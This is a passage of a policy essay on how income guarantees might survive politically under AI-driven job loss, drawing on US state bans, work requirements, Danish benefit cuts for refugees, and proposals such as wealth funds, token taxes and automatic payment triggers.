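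Iowa's law allowed the existing pilot to run until the spring of 2026. The pilot's researchers then reported that participants had unusually high levels of hope, which studies in other states had not found (Curran, 2026, *Iowa basic income program generates an outcome not found in other states*). By then, the ban prevented local governments in Iowa from starting another pilot.

When health officials in Douglas County, Kansas, included a guaranteed income for low-income single mothers in a five-year plan, the state legislature responded, before the programme existed, with a bill to stop cities and counties from adopting one. Governor Laura Kelly, a Democrat, usually favours leaving such decisions to local officials. But in her *Messages from the Governor* (2025), she said she would let the bill become law without her signature because a guaranteed income might raise local property taxes, which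 she considered too high already. Even a sympathetic politician can find it hard to defend a payment to a small group when the taxpayers who would fund it are also her voters.

Texas used the courts to stop a cash pilot in Harris County, which includes Houston. Attorney General Ken Paxton argued that the county violated the state constitution by choosing recipients at random from those who qualified and by not limiting how they could spend the money. The Texas Supreme Court blocked the payments while it considered the case (Route Fifty, *States take aim at local basic income programs*, 2024).

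Many local politicians want more cash programmes. The Foundation for Government Accountability itself counts more than 170 mayors who support them. In February 2026 the coalition Mayors for a Guaranteed Income criticised the dismantling of federal aid, and its founder, Michael Tubbs, said that state leaders were "picking up the slack" (Nelson, 2026, *Mayors pushing for guaranteed income decry the dismantling of federal aid programs*). The state bans would not prevent Congress from creating a national guarantee, and later legislatures can repeal them. *Senate Bill No. 468* (Holscher, 2026) proposed repealing Kansas's ban less than a year after it became law.

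## Would work requirements or the exclusion of migrants make a guarantee last?

Work requirements probably make a benefit easier to pass and expand, but they do little for people who cannot find work. Excluding migrants may also win votes, though there is hardly any evidence that it protects a benefit for long. The two rules address the common objections that an income guarantee would pay people who could work but don't, and people who have only just arrived.

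### The benefit that kept growing

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the most successful American cash benefit for poor families of working age, goes only to people with earnings. In 2025 it paid a parent of two children 40 cents for each dollar she earned up to $17,880, for a maximum of $7,152. The credit shrinks at higher incomes.

Congress introduced the EITC in 1975 as a temporary credit of up to $400. Presidents Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all signed large expansions, and the credit has risen with prices since the 1980s. It now pays roughly $60 billion a year to more than 20 million households, several times what TANF spends on cash. Over the same decades, AFDC benefits lost about half their value, and many states abolished general assistance, their own cash aid for poor adults without children. Michigan ended its program in 1991, cutting off about 80,000 people.

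The EITC has advantages besides its work condition, which is the obvious explanation for this difference. It arrives as a tax refund, so politicians can call it a tax cut. Employers like it because it makes low-paid jobs more attractive. Most of the money also goes to families with children. In 2025 a worker without children could get at most $649, less than a tenth of the maximum for a parent of two. Congress nearly tripled the maximum for childless workers for 2021, then let it fall back. If working were enough to make people seem deserving, these workers should have done much better.

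A displaced worker would also lose the EITC just when she needed it. If a parent of two loses a job that pays $18,000, she loses the credit as well, and her yearly income falls by about $25,000.

### What the 2025 work rules have done so far

In July 2025 Congress added work requirements to Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, and tightened them in SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food. Both are large programmes that do not pay cash. The Medicaid rule requires adults in states that chose to extend the programme to more people to work or volunteer for 80 hours a month or study at least half-time, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026).

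Nebraska applied its Medicaid work requirement early, to new applicants in May 2026 and to existing members in July. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) counted at least 1,090 people who had lost or been refused coverage by the autumn. Of the existing members who lost coverage, 92% had not sent in the information the state asked for. The state did not specify why another 4,434 applicants could not enrol, so the real number may be much higher.

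The Center, which opposes the rule, concludes that people are losing coverage because of red tape, not because they aren't working. The figures do not quite prove this, since people who are not working have less reason to return the form. But evidence from Arkansas supports the Center's view. The state introduced a similar rule in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage before a court stopped it. Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, found no increase in employment, and more than 95% of the people subject to the rule seemed either to meet it already or to qualify for an exemption.

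Most other states were due to begin Medicaid work requirements in January 2027. In November 2026 the Trump administration let them wait until July 2027 before removing anyone. They had until 11 December to decide whether to wait, according to *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026). Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the requirements to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034.

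The number of people on SNAP fell by 5.5 million, or 13%, in the year to July 2026, and an estimated 2 million of those people were children, according to Castro (2026), in *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom*. Children do not have to work, but a household gets less when a parent fails to meet the work requirement. The administration disputes that the law caused the fall. However, a better job market is an unlikely explanation, because unemployment stayed at about 4% and SNAP participation fell in every state except Alaska, as Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Tracker* shows.

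It is harder to say how much of the decline the work test caused. The same law also made states pay more of SNAP's costs, pressed them to reduce errors, and ended eligibility for many immigrants living in the country legally. The decline also began before some of the main changes had taken full effect.

The political history of SNAP matters at least as much for an income guarantee as these numbers. Adults without children have faced a work test since 1996. In 2025 Congress expanded the test, raising the upper age from 54 to 64 and including parents whose youngest child is at least 14, which suggests that the existing test had not satisfied critics. But SNAP survived the reform that abolished AFDC and still reaches 36 million people. A work test may help a programme survive while also giving its opponents an easy way to shrink it.

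### A work test without work

A work test assumes that people who look for a job can find one. States used to be able to suspend SNAP's work test in areas that did not have enough jobs. Since 2025 they can generally do so only where unemployment is above 10%. American unemployment peaked at 10.0% after the financial crisis, so a county with the national average rate would not have qualified even then.

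AI could cause a lot of hardship without reaching that threshold. Suppose 5% of a county's workers are in one occupation and half of them lose their jobs. Local unemployment rises from 4% to 6.5%, and an accountant who has applied for every vacancy within 50 miles still has to find 80 hours of work a month.

A government could solve this by offering the work itself. India's rural job guarantee promised each household up to 100 days of paid work a year and lasted almost two decades. In December 2025 parliament replaced it with a scheme that promises 125 days but requires the states to pay more of the cost. In a much smaller experiment, the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered a job to everyone who had been unemployed for more than a year. Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, found that participants had higher incomes and felt more secure and valued.

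A **job guarantee** does well on reciprocity, and it may restore some of the status that cash cannot. It costs more than cash because somebody has to organise and supervise the work. Under AI, the hard part is deciding what work people would do. If software can do an office task for a few cents, paying a person to do it is effectively a benefit that requires attendance, and voters would probably notice. Looking after old people or coaching children would be easier to defend, since many people want a human being to do it, but some displaced office workers would not be good at it.

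The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a **participation income** in 1996. It would pay everyone who contributes to society through a job, study, care for relatives or volunteering, as well as people who are retired, ill or looking for work. De Wispelaere and Stirton objected in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007) that officials would either have to check on millions of people at great expense or accept almost any claim, in which case the condition would mean little.

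Medicaid's 80-hour rule is close to a participation test, since volunteering and study count, and the results from Nebraska support the objection. The state renewed coverage for 2,449 people because they met the rule. All but about 70 of them (97%) qualified by earning at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Officials can often confirm wages from existing records, but no employer reports the hours someone spends caring for a father with dementia. Nebraska exempts many parents and people in poor health, so carers may have kept their coverage that way. If most claimants had no wages, nearly all of them would have to supply their own proof of their hours or exemption.

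A looser version might work better. The state could assume that people contribute unless it had evidence that they did not, or accept a short yearly declaration. This would protect more of the people whom everyone considers deserving. It is unclear whether it would still satisfy voters, because one news story about a man who signs the declaration and surfs all day could greatly reduce their support.

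### Keeping migrants out

People who like the idea of a basic income may not have thought about who would get it. In *The Limits of Social Solidarity* (2006), Bay and Pedersen reported that most Norwegians favoured a basic income at first, but that many supporters changed their minds when they heard that non-citizen immigrants would also receive it.

Conjoint experiments can compare this objection with others. *Citizens’ Opinions About Basic Income Proposals Compared* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont, 2019) used one to study opinions of different schemes in Finland and Switzerland. *The multidimensionality of public support for basic income* (Laenen, Van Hootegem and Rossetti) used a similar experiment in Belgium and found that some types of basic income were more popular than others, so a single poll question about "basic income" can overstate or understate support. *What’s not to like?*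 (Rincón, Vlandas and Hiilamo) used a second Finnish experiment and found no clear preference between universal and targeted payments, though respondents did prefer schemes with conditions on recipients' behaviour and schemes funded by taxing the rich.

These experiments measure first reactions to a description, not votes. When Switzerland voted on a basic income in 2016, only 23% supported it. A version that excluded foreigners would have needed another 27 points to pass. Opinions may also depend on what people expect a scheme to achieve. *Basic Income in Belgium survey* (Laenen, Mulayi and Francisco) describes an experiment with 3,000 people that varied a basic income's size, coverage, and effects on poverty and unemployment.

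### What Denmark's lower benefits did

In July 2002, Denmark cut benefits by about 40% for refugees who received residency from then on. The government said that the lower rate, called Start Aid, would help them find work faster. Refugees who had received residency just before that date kept the old rate. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Welfare Cuts for Refugees* (Dustmann, Andersen and Landersø, 2024) compares the two groups, who were alike in almost everything else.

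At first, the cut raised employment, as intended, and doubled average earnings, though from a very low level. But the effect on employment was gone after five years. Most refugees did not find work, so their families became poorer. Adults in families with children had about $800 a month after the reform instead of $1,400, and the share with less than $750, roughly the American poverty line, rose from almost none to about half.

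| Outcome | Residency just before the cut | Residency just after |
|---|---|---|
| Adults convicted of a crime committed in their first five years | 9% | 15% |
| The same for adolescents aged 14 to 18 on arrival | 16% | 28% |
| Years of schooling, children aged 7 to 14 on arrival | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Those children's yearly earnings 15 to 16 years later | $13,570 | $10,150 |

Much of the crime was shoplifting from supermarkets. The groups were small, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The increase in convictions among adolescents could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 percentage points. Still, all the outcomes moved in the same direction. Dustmann and colleagues estimate that after 15 to 16 years the reform had produced a net loss of about $12,000 per family, although it might have looked like a success if evaluated after a year or two.

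Women reacted differently from men. An earlier paper on the same reform, *Lowering Welfare Benefits* (Andersen, Dustmann and Landersø), found that many women left the labour force. *The effect of welfare benefit reductions on the integration of refugees* (Arendt, 2020) found that after two later Danish cuts, men got jobs faster but women did not. Crime rose again, most clearly among women.

The result that matters most for AI is that the effect of the Danish benefit cut depended on local demand for labour. The authorities assigned refugees to different areas. Where employers wanted low-skilled workers, the cut raised refugees' earnings by almost 40% over five years and reduced public spending on them by 60%. Where employers did not, the effect on employment was gone after a year, and earnings did not clearly change. Newly arrived refugees are very different from laid-off programmers, but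 it is hard to see why lower benefits would help programmers more in a country with few vacancies. Cutting payments to displaced workers would then mainly make them poorer, and some of the harm would appear later in their children's lives.

### Does exclusion protect everyone else?

Supporters of exclusion argue that a generous welfare state can survive only if voters believe it is for people who belong to it. They can point to Denmark, where benefits for natives are still generous by international standards and the Social Democrats returned to office in 2019 after adopting a strict line on immigration. A national guarantee could also attract people from poorer countries. Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2020), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, estimated that Denmark's lower benefits for immigrants reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year. If voters react to the number of arrivals,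 as Hatton's European figures suggest, fewer arrivals might mean less hostility.

The opposite argument is that the first exclusion makes the next one easier. Migrants usually cannot vote, so politicians risk little by excluding them, and once officials have rules for sorting residents, they can change those rules to exclude more people. In Denmark, a centre-left government abolished Start Aid in 2012. A new government brought back a lower rate for new arrivals in 2015 and extended it the next year to refugees already living in the country. It also capped social assistance for everybody and required long-term claimants to work 225 hours a year, so excluding migrants had evidently not protected native claimants.

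American history is similar. The 1996 law that abolished AFDC also removed most legal immigrants from food stamps, so natives and immigrants lost benefits together. Congress reversed part of the exclusion within six years by restoring food stamps to many immigrants, but it excluded a large number again in 2025.

The evidence from the two countries doesn't show what would have happened without exclusion, and the same politicians often want both to exclude migrants and to cut benefits for natives. Exclusion may therefore have slowed the cuts for natives. But the evidence that it creates lasting support is weak, while the harm to the people excluded is well documented.

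A residence requirement might answer part of the objection with fewer drawbacks than excluding migrants. Alaska pays its dividend to people who have lived in the state for a full calendar year, wherever they were born. A waiting period of a year or two would deter people from moving just to collect a payment, and it would give migrants time to contribute. It would probably not satisfy voters who object to migrants as such. In a wave of AI job losses, recent arrivals might also lose their jobs before they qualified.

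### How current proposals compare

Most proposals for dealing with AI job loss include some of the features that seem to have protected earlier programmes. The table lists these features for four proposals, some of which a government could combine.

| Proposal | Features that might protect it | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Recipients are back in work and have a work history | Whether it helps when few jobs are left |
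| Public wealth fund that pays dividends | Nearly everyone receives money, which can grow with profits | Whether a government would leave the returns to residents |
| Levy on AI companies | Most voters do not pay it directly | How long the revenue would last |
| Payments triggered by unemployment | They start without a new vote | Whether the trigger suits slow or permanent job loss |

Wage insurance has the best record on a small scale. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered older workers half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would have used up the $10,000 in the first year. Covering permanent falls in pay would require a much longer scheme.

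A **public wealth fund** would pay most if AI replaced many workers, which is when people would need it most. AI companies would probably be very profitable in that case, and the fund's shares would rise in value. If AI fell short of expectations, the dividend would be small, but more people would still have jobs. In a slump, however, share prices and employment would fall together, so payments would shrink as more people needed them. Averaging the payments over several years, as Alaska once did, would reduce this problem.

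Many countries have no large AI companies whose shares they could take. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country. This would also give companies less reason to move their headquarters abroad. Whether countries could enforce such a rule against American or Chinese companies depends on their power as much as on the rule's design.

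A **levy on AI companies** could be a token tax, which charges for AI use by the amount of text or other data processed. Growiec and colleagues expect it to reduce inequality at first but to raise a shrinking share of national income later. Software can run on any suitable machine, so as AI improves, computers and robots become the scarce resource and their owners collect most of the income. A guarantee funded only by a token tax might therefore run short just as human work lost its value. AI companies could also avoid some of the tax by manipulating their prices. A tax on all capital income would keep raising money for longer, but capital is easy to move to another country.

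Alex Bores's AI Dividend combines a token tax and public stakes in AI companies with automatic triggers, which would start direct payments to Americans when economic indicators crossed set levels. In Semafor, Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of the federal budget. That is the cost before the government taxes any of it back, and Bores's payments could be smaller. But Bourne is right that a trigger does not provide the money. A government would have to build up its stakes years before the payments began.

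The scheme could fail if its trigger is badly chosen. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is high and has risen over the previous two years. After the financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as rising. Congress allowed states to look back three years instead, but many still lost the extra weeks of benefits in 2012. If AI pushed unemployment to 12% and it stayed there, this kind of trigger would end the payments within a few years. A trigger based on the level of unemployment would avoid this, but it would miss people who had given up looking for work. A trigger based on the share of adults with jobs would account for them, but that share also falls as a population ages.

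Automatic payments have a major advantage over compensation for a particular cause, because recipients don't have to prove that AI took their jobs. But unlike older programmes, the scheme has no recipients until the trigger is reached, so a government looking for savings could repeal it before anyone had received a payment worth defending.
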